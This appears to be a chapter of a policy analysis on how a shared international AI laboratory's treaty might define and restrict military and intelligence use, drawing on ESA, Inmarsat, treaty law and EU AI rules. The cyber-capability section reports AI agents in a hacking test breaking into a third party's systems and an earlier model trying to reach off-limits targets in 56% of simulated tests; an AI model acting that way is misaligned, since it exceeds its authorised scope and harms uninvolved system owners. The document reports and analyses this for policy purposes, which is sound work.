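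In June 2025, ESA's council passed an enabling resolution for European Resilience from Space, a programme that combines frequent, detailed images of the Earth with navigation and telecommunications. ESA (2025) described the programme's aims as resilience and security. By October the agency's head, Josef Aschbacher, was speaking openly of defence. He said that the convention needed no amendment because the members had discussed "peaceful purposes" at length the year before, according to a press report reprinted in Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*. He considered the members' request for such a programme the best proof that they accepted this interpretation.

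Ministers meeting in Bremen in November approved €22.3 billion for the whole agency, 31% more than in 2022. In its statement on the meeting, ESA (2025) announced a "clear mandate" to use space applications for "non-aggressive defence purposes". According to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025), the new programme received €1.35 billion, which is about 6% of the total. Governments had until the following year to add more. ESA also signed a letter of intent with Poland to study a new centre there for security and dual-use work.

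On 30 January 2026, ESA named Laurent Jaffart head of a new Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity Directorate. Parsonson reports in *Europe in Space* that the directorate's tasks include work in line with the defence priorities of the member states, the EU and European defence agencies. ESA maintained that this work would comply with the convention.

### Has ESA's reading always been the same?

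When Parsonson asked about Article II, ESA replied that the agency and its members had "consistently" interpreted it in line with the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. Under that interpretation, the article prohibits aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace but allows ESA to develop defence technology.

This claim has some merit. ESA's early abstention from defence work does not prove that its lawyers thought such work illegal, because a body can believe it may do something and still not do it for many years. The EU Institute for Security Studies also reported the legal conclusion in 2003, more than twenty years before the Bremen mandate. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, thinks that ESA's broader interpretation is at least twenty years old and that member states have shown they are comfortable with it by voting for programmes with defence aspects.

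The agency's other legal papers give it less support. Ferrazzani (2016), in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution*, explained that "exclusively peaceful purposes" must be read with regard to the UN Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and customary law. The agency's legal department repeated this in *The European Space Agency as a mechanism and an actor* (2018). Neither paper concludes that defence is therefore allowed. Both refer readers to the texts that lawyers had disagreed about since the 1960s.

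The best evidence against the claim comes from ESA's previous head, Johann-Dietrich Wörner. In December 2019 he told a conference in Helsinki that he would normally agree that defence is peaceful, but that the member states had a "rather radical interpretation" of peaceful purposes, so ESA was not working on any military project, the Jersey Evening Post reported. He was attributing this to how the members understood the clause, rather than to a choice not to do military work that it allowed. In an interview with Innovation News Network, he said that some people inside ESA thought its contacts with the European Defence Agency already went too far, while others wanted more.

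ESA described the Bremen mandate as "an historic change", which also fits poorly with the claim of consistency, and according to Breaking Defense the agency had disavowed any connection with defence for its first fifty years. Most plausibly, ESA's lawyers adopted the non-aggressive reading by about 2003, and the members as a group accepted it only between 2019 and 2025. The claim of consistency is therefore roughly true of the lawyers since 2003 but hard to believe of the member states.

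ESA's procedure helps explain how the change could happen without an amendment. Most of its large projects are optional programmes, which only the interested members join and pay for. According to the legal department's 2018 paper, the council must first verify that each programme's scope and objectives fit the convention, then accept it by a majority of all member states. Twelve of the 23 members are enough. When those twelve governments vote to approve a set of satellites, they are in effect deciding what "peaceful" means. All 23 would have had to accept an amendment to Article II.

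Even if everyone agreed that "peaceful" means "non-aggressive", the rule would be hard to apply. In 2008 the Transnational Institute asked how ESA would know if a member used the agency's information to prepare an attack, and what ESA would do if a government described a war as a humanitarian emergency. The new programme has the same problem because each contributor to the pooled system would keep full control of its own satellites, as Aschbacher told an audience in Brussels, according to ESA. Governments would therefore decide how to use the satellites, even if ESA promised that the purposes were non-aggressive.

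### Inmarsat and ships at war

Inmarsat faced the question as a seller, because its customers' navies wanted to use its service. Under Article 3(3) of Inmarsat's *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976), the organisation "shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes". Like CERN's Article II, the sentence is about the organisation's conduct and does not mention its users.

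Other parts of the convention made it difficult to exclude warships. Article 1 defines a ship as a vessel of any type operating at sea, and expressly includes submersibles. Article 7 opens the satellites to ships of all nations and forbids the council to discriminate by nationality. When governments wanted to exclude warships, they did so explicitly, as in a separate 1985 agreement on using Inmarsat terminals in foreign ports and coastal waters.

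Inmarsat at first let ships involved in an armed conflict use its satellites only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes. This rule fell between the two standard readings of "peaceful". A navy at peace could use the service for ordinary traffic, which the non-military reading would forbid. But a warship defending its own country against an invader could not, even though the non-aggressive reading would allow it.

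By 1995 Inmarsat had changed its policy to allow use by peacekeeping and peacemaking forces acting under the authority of the UN Security Council, even when they had to fight to carry out their mission. This happened without an amendment to Article 3(3). The convention gives the new policy some support, because Article 12 requires the assembly of member states to ensure that Inmarsat's activities are consistent with the UN Charter, and a force that the Security Council has authorised is acting under the Charter. The title of Wolf von Noorden's 1995 article on the subject in the *Journal of Space Law* describes the matter as "a question of treaty interpretation".

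Gantt suggests that naval use of Inmarsat could be evidence for the non-aggressive reading, but Inmarsat's 1995 policy makes that doubtful. The policy covered a frigate enforcing a Security Council embargo, but not one repelling an attack on its own coast without a UN mandate. Self-defence is lawful without a mandate, so Inmarsat was still refusing some non-aggressive uses.

Reinterpreting the clause was faster than amending it because it avoided ratification. A formal amendment had to be ratified by two-thirds of the member states, and those states' investors had to hold two-thirds of the shares. An amendment to let aircraft use the system took four years, and another, for users on land, was still waiting after more than six. Officials who need to answer a navy's request within a month will naturally prefer reinterpretation.

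Intelsat, a larger satellite organisation of the same period, had a more plainly worded agreement. As Gantt describes it, the operative articles barred "military purposes" from a minor category called specialised services and did not use the phrase "peaceful purposes". They put no limit on military use of the ordinary public service, which carried military messages. By Gantt's account, the technology made it practically impossible to tell government traffic from private traffic. An AI laboratory offering hosted access could at least inspect the requests it receives, unless the members insist on keeping them confidential.

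### How later practice changes a treaty

The rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties made these changes possible. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3)(b), the members' later practice in applying the treaty can also be evidence of its meaning, if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation".

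The UN Security Council is a well-known example. Article 27 of the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important decisions, so an abstention by one of them would seem to block a resolution. But since the 1940s the council has treated resolutions as valid even when a permanent member abstained, and other governments have gone along with this. The International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971, and the phrase "concurring votes" is still in the Charter.

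Practice has to show that all the parties agree, but they need not all have acted. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Suppose fifteen governments pay for a defence satellite as an optional ESA programme and eight stay out, some on principle and some to save money. The eight have never said that defence is peaceful, but their delegates sat in the council that accepted the programme. If they raised no legal objection, the fifteen can argue that everyone has now agreed. A government that reads "peaceful" as non-military therefore has to object in writing, and should probably do so again each time a similar programme comes up.

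The commission also noted that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone. Parsonson suggests that ESA can act on any interpretation of "exclusively peaceful" that its members agree on. That goes too far, because the phrase could not cover a war of conquest even if every member agreed that it did. But lawyers have disagreed for sixty years about whether "peaceful" means non-military or non-aggressive, so a council can present a move from the first reading to the second as interpretation rather than amendment.

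CERN's rule against "work for military requirements" would be much harder to reinterpret in the same way. Officials could still argue about where civilian security ends, but they could not claim that a defence ministry's order for a radar is non-military.

### What flexibility gained, and for whom

Defenders of ESA's course can reasonably reply that an organisation limited to what its founders pictured in 1975 might have become useless to the governments that fund it. In a foreword for the convention's thirtieth anniversary, Jean-Jacques Dordain, then head of the agency, praised the convention as "visionary enough" to let ESA evolve, according to ESA. He was writing about the agency's growth in general, but the argument applies to defence too.

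The alternatives to using ESA for defence work were not attractive. The EU Institute for Security Studies thought in 2003 that using ESA for both civilian and military work would avoid duplication and save money. Parsonson regrets the effect on science and exploration but could not find a replacement for ESA. France's and Germany's space agencies have national mandates, and the EU's agency depends on ESA's engineers. If Article II had clearly banned defence work, governments that wanted European reconnaissance satellites would have had to build a second organisation or persuade all 23 members to amend ESA's convention. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many of them would have considered that delay dangerous. Inmarsat's case is easier still, since few of its members can have wanted to cut off UN peacekeepers.

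The reply is stronger on usefulness than on consent. Notes for a September 2025 speech, published by Avionews, call ESA "the tool of its Member States", but those states differ. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland have traditions of military neutrality, and they joined ESA when it kept out of defence, which it no longer does.

Optional programmes ease this considerably, because a neutral country can refuse to pay for a reconnaissance satellite, but some drawbacks remain. Parsonson fears that defence will crowd out exploration. At Bremen the Earth-observation part of the new programme attracted €166.63 million against a target of €100 million, while human and robotic exploration received just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion that ESA had initially projected. The figures are consistent with this fear but do not prove it, since exploration still received about €200 million more than in the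 previous period, before inflation. He also points to the danger of attack. In March 2026 a Hezbollah missile struck a commercial satellite ground station in Israel that the group had described as a military target. A country that hosts shared equipment runs some of that risk even if it has not joined the military programme.

An AI laboratory would find it harder than ESA to let its members opt out of supporting military work. ESA can build a weather satellite with one group of members and a reconnaissance satellite with another. But a shared model is a single product, so a member that helps pay for its training also helps pay for whatever another member's army does with it. The laboratory could make the military training optional, but most of the model's ability would still come from the training that everyone funded. A vague clause would therefore impose more on a reluctant member of the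 laboratory than on a reluctant member of ESA.

### Fixing the meaning in the text

A drafter can prevent most of this drift by deciding what "peaceful" means, who interprets it, and how many votes it takes to change the interpretation.

The definition should come first, and an annex is a sensible place for it because it leaves room for detail. Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, and a written definition makes their intention clear. The members could choose either reading. If they want the non-aggressive one, they should state that national defence is allowed, so that a neutral government knows this before its parliament votes. For the non-military reading, a general ban with examples, as in the Antarctic Treaty, is safer than a closed list. Treaties often let the council amend annexes more easily than the main text, so the drafter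 should require the same amendment procedure for this annex as for the treaty itself.

If the treaty does not name an interpreter, the laboratory's own lawyers will usually give the first answer. They know the subject and can reply quickly, but they work for an organisation that needs money, which defence ministries have. A council vote gives the decision to the governments, though their delegates may care more about the project than about what "peaceful" means. An independent tribunal would be the most impartial option but also the slowest, and some governments will not let outside judges rule on their defence. A workable compromise is for the lawyers to advise in public and the council to vote on the legal question before it votes on the project, whereas ESA's procedure combines the two decisions.

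In a laboratory with seven members, four could change the meaning of "peaceful" by simple majority and five by a two-thirds vote, while unanimity would give each member a veto. Unanimity protects whatever the text already contains, so it is useful only after the members have agreed on a definition. ITER's parties required unanimity without first defining the word.

The council could also need only five of its seven members to rule that a use is not peaceful, but all seven to treat a new kind of use as peaceful. This would suit a country that fears gradual militarisation. A country that plans to build its air defence around the model would dislike it, because five other governments could take away a use it had come to depend on.

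An annex that adopted the non-military reading might contain the following text:

> "Peaceful purposes" excludes every use by or for armed forces, including for national defence, except scientific or medical research that serves no military purpose. The council may count further uses as peaceful only if every member votes in favour. The practice of the laboratory or of any member, or a member's silence, shall not be evidence of agreement to a different meaning.

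Requiring every member to vote in favour deals with abstentions, which caused the difficulty over Article 27 of the UN Charter. The last sentence is meant for governments like the eight in the satellite example, which would no longer have to object to every programme to protect their position. If all the members later want to allow defence work, they can still agree to that openly, and no clause in an earlier treaty can stop them. To keep some of the flexibility that ESA's defenders value, the treaty could schedule a review of the definition every five years, at which any government could propose a change and the others would have to respond.

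## Sorting military, intelligence and civilian uses of an AI model

The sample annex at the end of the previous section excludes every use "by or for armed forces". Under that wording, a defence ministry could not run its payroll on the shared model, but a civilian spy agency could use it to read another member's diplomatic mail. Few governments would choose that result. Whether the members want a ban, unanimous approval or national discretion, they first need to agree which uses the rule applies to.

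A drafter can sort uses by who the user is, what the user is trying to do, or what the use leads to. A police force and a civilian company that works for an army are good tests of any wording, because both are close to the boundary between categories.

### By user

A rule based on the user would cover anything that a defence ministry, armed force or intelligence agency does with the model. It is easy to apply. Under hosted access, the laboratory only has to know who holds each account and doesn't have to read anyone's requests.

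The rule also covers a lot of harmless work, such as an army accountant's spreadsheets or the charts a naval office publishes for merchant ships. It would even cover ordinary policing in countries such as France and Italy, where the Gendarmerie and the Carabinieri belong to the armed forces. A gendarme investigating a burglary in a French village would be a military user, but a police officer investigating one in Lyon would not.

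However, the rule does not cover contractors, because a private company that writes targeting software for an air force is not a defence body. Adding "or on behalf of" solves most of this problem. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, provides a precedent. Its duties for public authorities extend to private firms acting on their behalf, including under contract, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

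But a firm may not have a contract yet. ECNL (2022), a European civil-society group, pointed out that a draft of the EU's AI Act left unclear whether the military exemption covered systems that companies built on their own initiative to sell to armed forces. A drone start-up building such a system acts only on its own behalf, so even the longer wording would not cover it.

### By purpose

A rule based on purpose would cover any use that supports military operations or weapons, whoever the user is. The Antarctic Treaty works in much the same way. For AI, such a rule could use wording from the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which mentions weapons, other means and methods of warfare, and "systems that support military operations".

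This rule applies to both the contractor and the drone start-up, because both are working on weapons. It does not apply to the army accountant or the gendarme. Police forces may normally use the model too, unless they are doing something like guarding an army's supply convoy.

"Support" is hard to define. Fuel deliveries support military operations, and so do weather forecasts and repairs to a railway that carries both tanks and commuters. Read broadly, the rule would apply to a civilian meteorologist whose forecast an air force happens to use, but limiting "support" to helping fire weapons would exclude logistics, without which an army cannot fight for long. "Directly support", followed by examples, is probably the best compromise. The examples should show whether peacekeeping and conflict prevention count, since ECNL found it unclear whether "military purposes" in the draft AI Act covered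 them.

Purpose is also hard to observe. A request for the fastest route for forty lorries looks the same whether they carry grain or artillery shells, so the laboratory would have to trust the user or investigate.

### By effect

A rule based on effect would cover any use that contributes to physical harm, coercion (making people do something by force or threat) or intrusion (entering a computer, a building or a private conversation without permission). These are the effects that most opponents of military AI object to. The rule is also fairly resistant to the relabelling that helped ESA, because calling a missile strike "security" does not change its effect. The rule would cover the contractor if its software helps to hit a target, and a civilian spy agency if it breaks into a phone.

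The rule's main flaw is that it covers ordinary police work. An arrest is coercion and a search is an intrusion, even with a warrant, so the rule would apply to detectives who used the model to find a kidnapper. The treaty could exempt lawful policing, but the exemption would need limits because police forces also break up protests.

Armies do many things that hurt nobody, at least at the time, such as stockpiling supplies, simulating wars on computers, photographing a neighbour's airfields from orbit and paying for missiles that may never be fired. A rule based on effects could miss all of these, so it would be of little use to a neutral government that doesn't want to strengthen another country's army.

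"Contributes" also needs a limit, because otherwise the rule would again cover the meteorologist as soon as a pilot takes off. The rule could reasonably cover only harm that the user knew about or should have foreseen. Even then, the harm may occur months after the request, when it is too late for the laboratory to refuse.

### How AI law excludes military use

Several recent AI texts already draw lines of this kind, most of them based on purpose. Drafters can borrow their wording, but these lines exclude military AI from a set of rules rather than forbidding it.

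The EU's AI Act is the most detailed example. Under Article 2(3), in its 2026 wording, the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity uses them. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exclusion depends on the purpose or use, not the user. They give the example of a private operator that runs live facial recognition to gather intelligence at an intelligence agency's request, which the Act does not cover. The Act does apply to police work and to the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

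Systems often move between military, intelligence and civilian uses, and the Act's preamble covers these cases (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). If an army adopts a civilian system, the army's use is outside the Act. If a rescue service borrows a military system, it must ensure that the system complies. A company that sells one product to both soldiers and police must comply with the Act, but the soldiers' use of the product for defence may still fall outside it. The Act's rules therefore depend on the use, which suits a general-purpose model.

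The Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models, while the exclusion for scientific research in the same article mentions both. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, so the laboratory would presumably still have duties as the provider of such a model even if armies were among its users.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention has three exclusions, which cover national security, national defence and research. Under the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the text that went to the organisation's parliamentary assembly in April 2024, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. The defence exclusion is stronger and puts national defence outside the convention altogether, in wording taken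 from the organisation's founding statute.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security part a "blanket exemption". This fairly describes its breadth, since "related to" covers a great deal. But according to the Council of Europe, the convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and other international law still covers AI in defence.

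According to Minkara, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's work is "limited to the non-military domain". An earlier version, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the softer phrase "focuses on". The delegates evidently cared about the boundary, but they did not define it. The assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI excludes the civilian domain, also without defining it. A frontier model that serves both a hospital and a military headquarters belongs to both domains, and neither resolution mentions intelligence agencies.

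If a delegate copied the UN's formula, "This agreement is limited to the non-military domain," into the laboratory's treaty, it would leave military use of the shared model unregulated, even though it sounds like a civilian-only rule. If an army used the model, the other members would have no ground for complaint. A prohibition needs words such as "no member shall".

Governments would also have an incentive to interpret the copied words differently. They want an exclusion read broadly and a ban read narrowly, because both readings free them from rules. The word "exclusively" keeps the AI Act's exclusion narrow, but it would create a loophole in a ban, since a member could plan routes for ambulances and ammunition lorries in a single request and argue that the use was not exclusively military.

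### Why intelligence needs its own wording

A clause that mentions only armed forces and defence ministries will cover the same spying in some countries but not in others. France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, is part of the defence ministry, while Germany's, the BND, answers to the federal chancellery. The clause would therefore stop a French analyst, but not a German analyst, from putting an intercepted message into the model. A rule about military operations would not work much better, because both services also follow trade talks, elections and terrorist groups.

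"National security", the phrase used in both European texts, is a poor substitute. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines public security, which is mostly a police matter, in very similar terms (*The AI Act National Security Exception*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). The court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is, so a terrorism inquiry could move from one category to the other within a week. Vogiatzoglou adds that the member states have no common definition of national security and that agencies and police increasingly work together.

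Secrecy also prevents a council of foreign governments from checking an intelligence agency's purpose, because the agency will not explain why it wants ten thousand emails summarised. The council can usually check who the agency is, since most democracies acknowledge that their intelligence services exist even when everything they do is classified. A rule based on the user therefore suits intelligence agencies quite well, although it is crude for armies.

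Intelligence agencies may also use the model to spy on fellow members. In 2015, German media reported that the BND had helped the American NSA spy on French officials and the European Commission. France, Germany and the Commission are now partners in EFAI. A government might accept its partners' armies using a model it helped pay for, since those armies are probably allied with its own, but still object strongly to their spies using it.

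A definition could deal with these points as follows:

> "Intelligence use" means any use of the shared model, its outputs or a derived model by or for a public body that secretly collects or analyses information for the state, whichever ministry that body answers to. Each member shall list its bodies of this kind in an annex, but the definition also covers unlisted bodies. Police use to investigate a specific crime under judicial supervision is not intelligence use unless the police are acting for such a body. No member shall use the shared model, its outputs or a derived model to secretly collect or analyse information about another member's government or about the laboratory.

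"By or for" covers the private operator in the Commission's facial-recognition example. The laboratory can compare its accounts with the list. The sentence on policing allows a detective with a warrant to go through a suspect's messages, but it does not allow a police unit to keep secret files on a political movement. That sentence is weakest for joint teams, where an intelligence officer can ask a police colleague to type in the request. The other members would find that hard to prove.

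The ban on members spying on one another is a separate paragraph so that they can keep it even if they allow intelligence use in general. It protects the members' governments but not their citizens, because few states would agree not to spy on a terrorism suspect who holds another member's passport.

### Cyber capability as the hard case

All of these distinctions work worst in software security, because attackers and defenders do the same work until nearly the end. Both first find a flaw in a program, then usually write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. Defenders want the exploit to prove that the flaw is real and to test a repair, while attackers need it to get in. A flaw unknown to the people who maintain the software is called a zero-day.

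On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. Under OpenAI's rules, either of two abilities is enough:

- finding zero-days of every severity, and building working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from nothing more than a general goal

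In one of OpenAI's tests, the same discoveries served both attack and repair. The company gave Astra 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found two zero-days and used them as part of a test attack. OpenAI then began disclosing both to the maintainers so they could be fixed. The classification rests on OpenAI's own evaluations, but even if the exact level is wrong, a shared model anywhere near it would raise the same problem for a drafter.

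A user rule would stop a signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts communications, from checking the software that controls a power grid. That could be a loss, because such agencies often employ some of their country's best security engineers. Britain's national cyber-defence centre, for example, is part of its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ. Under a purpose rule, the agency could honestly say it was looking for flaws in order to protect the grid, then keep one and use it six months later against a foreign network. An effect rule would correctly identify the breach, but only after the break-in.

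An AI model can also break into systems without any user intending it. OpenAI's page refers to an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI later built simulated tests based on that incident and ran them without its cyber safeguards. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. No user in such a case has a forbidden purpose, so a rule based on purpose would not apply. The treaty should make whoever runs the model responsible for its intrusions, intended or not.

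Filtering requests is not a complete solution either. OpenAI is limiting Astra's advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders later, and it expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this can include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task stops if it is running through OpenAI's API. Such a stoppage could seriously hamper a grid operator responding to an attack.

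A rule based on what the user does with the flaw may work better. The treaty could let anyone, including an intelligence agency, use the model to look for flaws if they report each one to the maintainers within, say, 30 days and exploit it only to test systems whose owners agree. The council would then have to check whether a report arrived, which is much easier than finding out what an agency intended.

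This has drawbacks. Agencies that keep some flaws for spying would have to either report the ones they found with the shared model or hide them. Reporting also carries some risk, because attackers can study a published repair to work out the flaw and then attack hospitals that are slow to update. Some governments would refuse to report a flaw to a maintainer in a hostile country, so the treaty might need to let them report to the laboratory instead.

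### Six test cases

The table applies the three lines to six uses. "Yes" means that the line classes the use as military or intelligence. Whether the treaty forbids that use is a separate question. The user column is based on the assumption that the rule covers work done by or on behalf of a defence or intelligence body.

| Use of the model | Line by user | Line by purpose | Line by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
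| A defence ministry runs its payroll and translates documents | Yes | No, unless the documents serve an operation | No, unless a translation helps to plan an attack |
| A military hospital decides which patients to treat first | Yes | Open to dispute | No |
| A signals-intelligence agency defends a civilian power grid | Yes | No | No, if it stays inside networks whose owners agree |
| An intelligence agency analyses intercepted messages | Yes | Only if this supports military operations | Yes, if using the product of an intrusion counts |
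| An army selects targets in a war of self-defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers design a weapon | Yes, unless a company does it on its own initiative | Yes | Only if foreseeable later harm counts |

A clerk in the ministry's offices might use the same account to translate a canteen contract in the morning and a captured order in the afternoon. Translation therefore can't have a general exemption, although payroll can.

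Treating wounded soldiers supports operations in that some of them will return to the front. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, and they give enemy wounded the same protection. The treaty governing the model could exempt medical care on the same terms. A hospital that used the model to rank soldiers by how soon they could fight again would lose the exemption.

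Defending the grid is the best argument for an exception to a user rule, and the reporting condition for software flaws would make that exception safer. Members might still disagree if the grid also supplied an air base. For intercepted messages, only the test in the purpose column fails, because an agency reading a trade minister's messages before a negotiation is not supporting a military operation. The definition of intelligence use above therefore depends on the agency, not the topic.

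Target selection is a military use under all three lines, but a peaceful-purposes clause may still allow the army to do it, because a war of self-defence is lawful and, under the non-aggressive reading, a peaceful purpose. If the members want to forbid target selection in every war, they should name it in the clause.

A drafter should not sort uses by effect alone, because weapon design is plainly military even though a missile that exists only as a design has hurt nobody. It would probably be best to define military use by purpose and intelligence use by user, and to apply the effect test only to intrusions, which the treaty could cover whoever commits them. A defence ministry could then use the model for payroll, but the laboratory would need some way of knowing that the ministry was not also using its account to plan air strikes.

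## Banning military and intelligence use

Once the members have agreed which uses count as military or intelligence use, they can ban all of them or only those they name. The two bans would probably attract different governments. A neutral country might insist on the full ban, while a country with a large army might sign only the partial one.

### A general ban and a ban on named uses

A general ban needs only one sentence if an annex defines its terms:

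> No member shall put the shared model, its outputs or a derived model to military use or intelligence use, or allow any person or company under its jurisdiction to do so.

A ban on named uses lists what it forbids:

> No member shall use the shared model, its outputs or a derived model to select targets for attack, design weapons, enter computer systems without their owners' consent or search communications collected in bulk. Nor shall any member allow a person or company under its jurisdiction to use them for these purposes.

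Both sentences make each government responsible for the companies in its territory. They would therefore cover the drone start-up from the previous section.

A general ban covers new uses automatically, but a list of banned uses has to be amended to include them. Suppose an army discovers in 2029 that the model can simulate an invasion with thousands of artificial soldiers and show where the plan fails. A general ban already forbids this, because the simulation supports a military operation. Under the list above, the army could go ahead until the members agreed to add this use, and the army's own government might vote against that.

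A list is easier to follow, though, because an officer can check a planned use against four items. Under a general ban, every doubtful case becomes an argument about what "military" means. The members also have to decide how to treat unlisted uses. Lawyers often read a list of prohibitions as permission for everything else, so a government that wants a say over unlisted uses should ask for a separate rule.

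### What a ban would gain

A general ban lets rivals share a laboratory without arming one another. Suppose two neighbours with a disputed border both join. Under a ban, each government is paying for medical software and battery research, and doesn't have to explain to its parliament why it is helping to pay for the other army's targeting software. The ban works best under hosted access, because neighbours with national copies of the model could rely only on each other's promise to comply.

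Brundage makes the broadest argument for a civilian laboratory. He thinks highly capable AI will expose everyone to risk, so neither a company seeking profit nor a government pursuing its own interests should develop the most dangerous systems. He hopes every country, including China, will eventually take part. He also thinks a technology's origins affect how it develops. Nuclear energy began in a military project, while AI began in companies, and he prefers the name "CERN for AI" to "Manhattan Project" partly because it gives AI a different start from nuclear energy's.

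Brundage adds a security argument. If the joint project came to hold most of the world's AI capacity, rival armies' systems would make up a shrinking share of that capacity, and governments could spend less on their own military AI. This argument depends on the project becoming dominant, so it would not apply to a laboratory of EFAI's size, which could stay entirely civilian without much affecting what the American or Chinese armed forces can do.

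His support for a ban is also more tentative than his definition of the project suggests. Asked about the plan for military uses, he answers "I'm not sure" and calls the question one of the hardest. One of his ideas is to keep the frontier project civilian and negotiate arms control agreements for weaker systems, such as autonomous weapons. Another is to let the project develop defensive military technology and spread it worldwide, so that no country gains an advantage from attacking. He would also consider giving intelligence services some of the project's technology to help them find secret rival projects, as long as the participants still saw the project as neutral.

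The general ban above would forbid that last use, because it covers anything an intelligence agency does with the model. Members who want to allow it would need to write an exception. He also suggests that an agency such as the American NSA regularly test the laboratory's defences. This would need no exception, because the testers would be attacking the laboratory's computers rather than using its model. He accepts that even this could make it look as if the security services had taken control of the project.

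A ban would also make it easier to run the laboratory as a civilian institution. Belfield writes that work at the highest security levels involves intrusive vetting, needing permission to travel to conferences, windowless rooms and, in many government facilities, a citizenship requirement. A laboratory with staff from rival countries could hardly apply that last rule. But a ban would remove only some of these burdens, because thieves will want the weights of a civilian model too.

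Finally, a ban can give the laboratory's buildings legal protection in wartime. Under Article 52 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre would probably meet that test if an army used it to select targets, but would not if it served only hospitals and universities. This protection matters most to the host country, but it is legal rather than physical and works only if the enemy believes the ban is being followed and respects the law.

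### What a ban would cost

Abecassis and colleagues raise the opposite concern. They argue that states without their own frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese suppliers, who can withdraw their systems, or fall behind as others make breakthroughs in military operations, including cyberattacks that could make conventional defences obsolete. In their memo, they promise that a joint project would strengthen its members' military capabilities, and they propose no limit on military use. They leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or release them openly.

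The memo explains how such a gap could arise better than it shows how large the gap would be. It cites real cyberattacks and tests in which models find software flaws, but it doesn't estimate what an army loses by using a slightly older model. Judging by its figures, the loss could be modest for now. It puts some open models three months behind the best closed ones in one place and more than six months behind in another. An army that the treaty barred from the shared model could download an open one and be less than a year behind.

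But the authors expect security agencies in the leading countries to stop the release of the most capable open models, which would leave an army barred from the joint model reliant on a foreign supplier. They argue that defence planning should not depend on a system whose owner can revoke access. This is a serious objection to a general ban. A government might pay for a joint model to reduce its dependence on the United States, yet its army, perhaps the user with the most to fear from a sudden cut-off, would still depend on American companies.

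Such a government could stay out of the laboratory or build a second model for its army. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it $20.6 billion, and they doubt that any mid-sized economy could sustain such a programme alone. Several governments might therefore leave together and form a military laboratory. If three of seven equal contributors did so, each of the remaining four would have to pay 75% more to keep the civilian laboratory's budget unchanged.

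A ban may also constrain only the honest members. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States, which had given up its own programme, kept its promise. A shared model would be easier to misuse in secret than a germ factory, at least for a member with a national copy, and the honest members would have helped fund the model that gave the cheat its advantage. This risk supports hosted access and the checks discussed in a later section as much as it counts against a ban.

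### Does an allied project need a ban to be peaceful?

Belfield scores his American-led allied project as more "peaceful" than either a private or a purely national one. By this he means that the project does not run an excessive risk of instability or war, for example because a rival state sees it as a threat. This differs from the meaning in a peaceful-purposes clause, since a project could meet his definition while supplying every army in the alliance.

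His main reason is that a rival would have less cause to fear a surprise attack. One president could order such an attack in secret, but it would be hard to involve several allied governments and companies without anyone noticing. A joint project would also have to tell its members when it starts a large training run and what its safety tests find, and it could share some of that information with the rival as reassurance. He thinks a rival that felt threatened by a purely American project might respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, blockades or even threats of military strikes.

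The score is his own judgement, and other parts of his plan weaken it. He expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult its allies, which would make a surprise attack easier to plan. He prefers to compare the project to the F-35, a fighter jet that the United States developed with its allies, and notes that the Americans get the jet first and gain the most for their defence. That comparison implies military use, although he proposes no rule for or against it. He also does not compare the allied project with a civilian one, so he leaves open whether a ban would make it even more peaceful.

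Belfield would keep adversaries out because of the risk of theft, and regards a joint American and Chinese project as neither feasible nor desirable. A ban would benefit a group of close allies much less than it would benefit Brundage's group, because close allies already plan to fight on the same side. The choice should therefore depend heavily on the members' relations with one another, since rivals cannot work together at all without a general ban, while allies may lose more from one than they gain.

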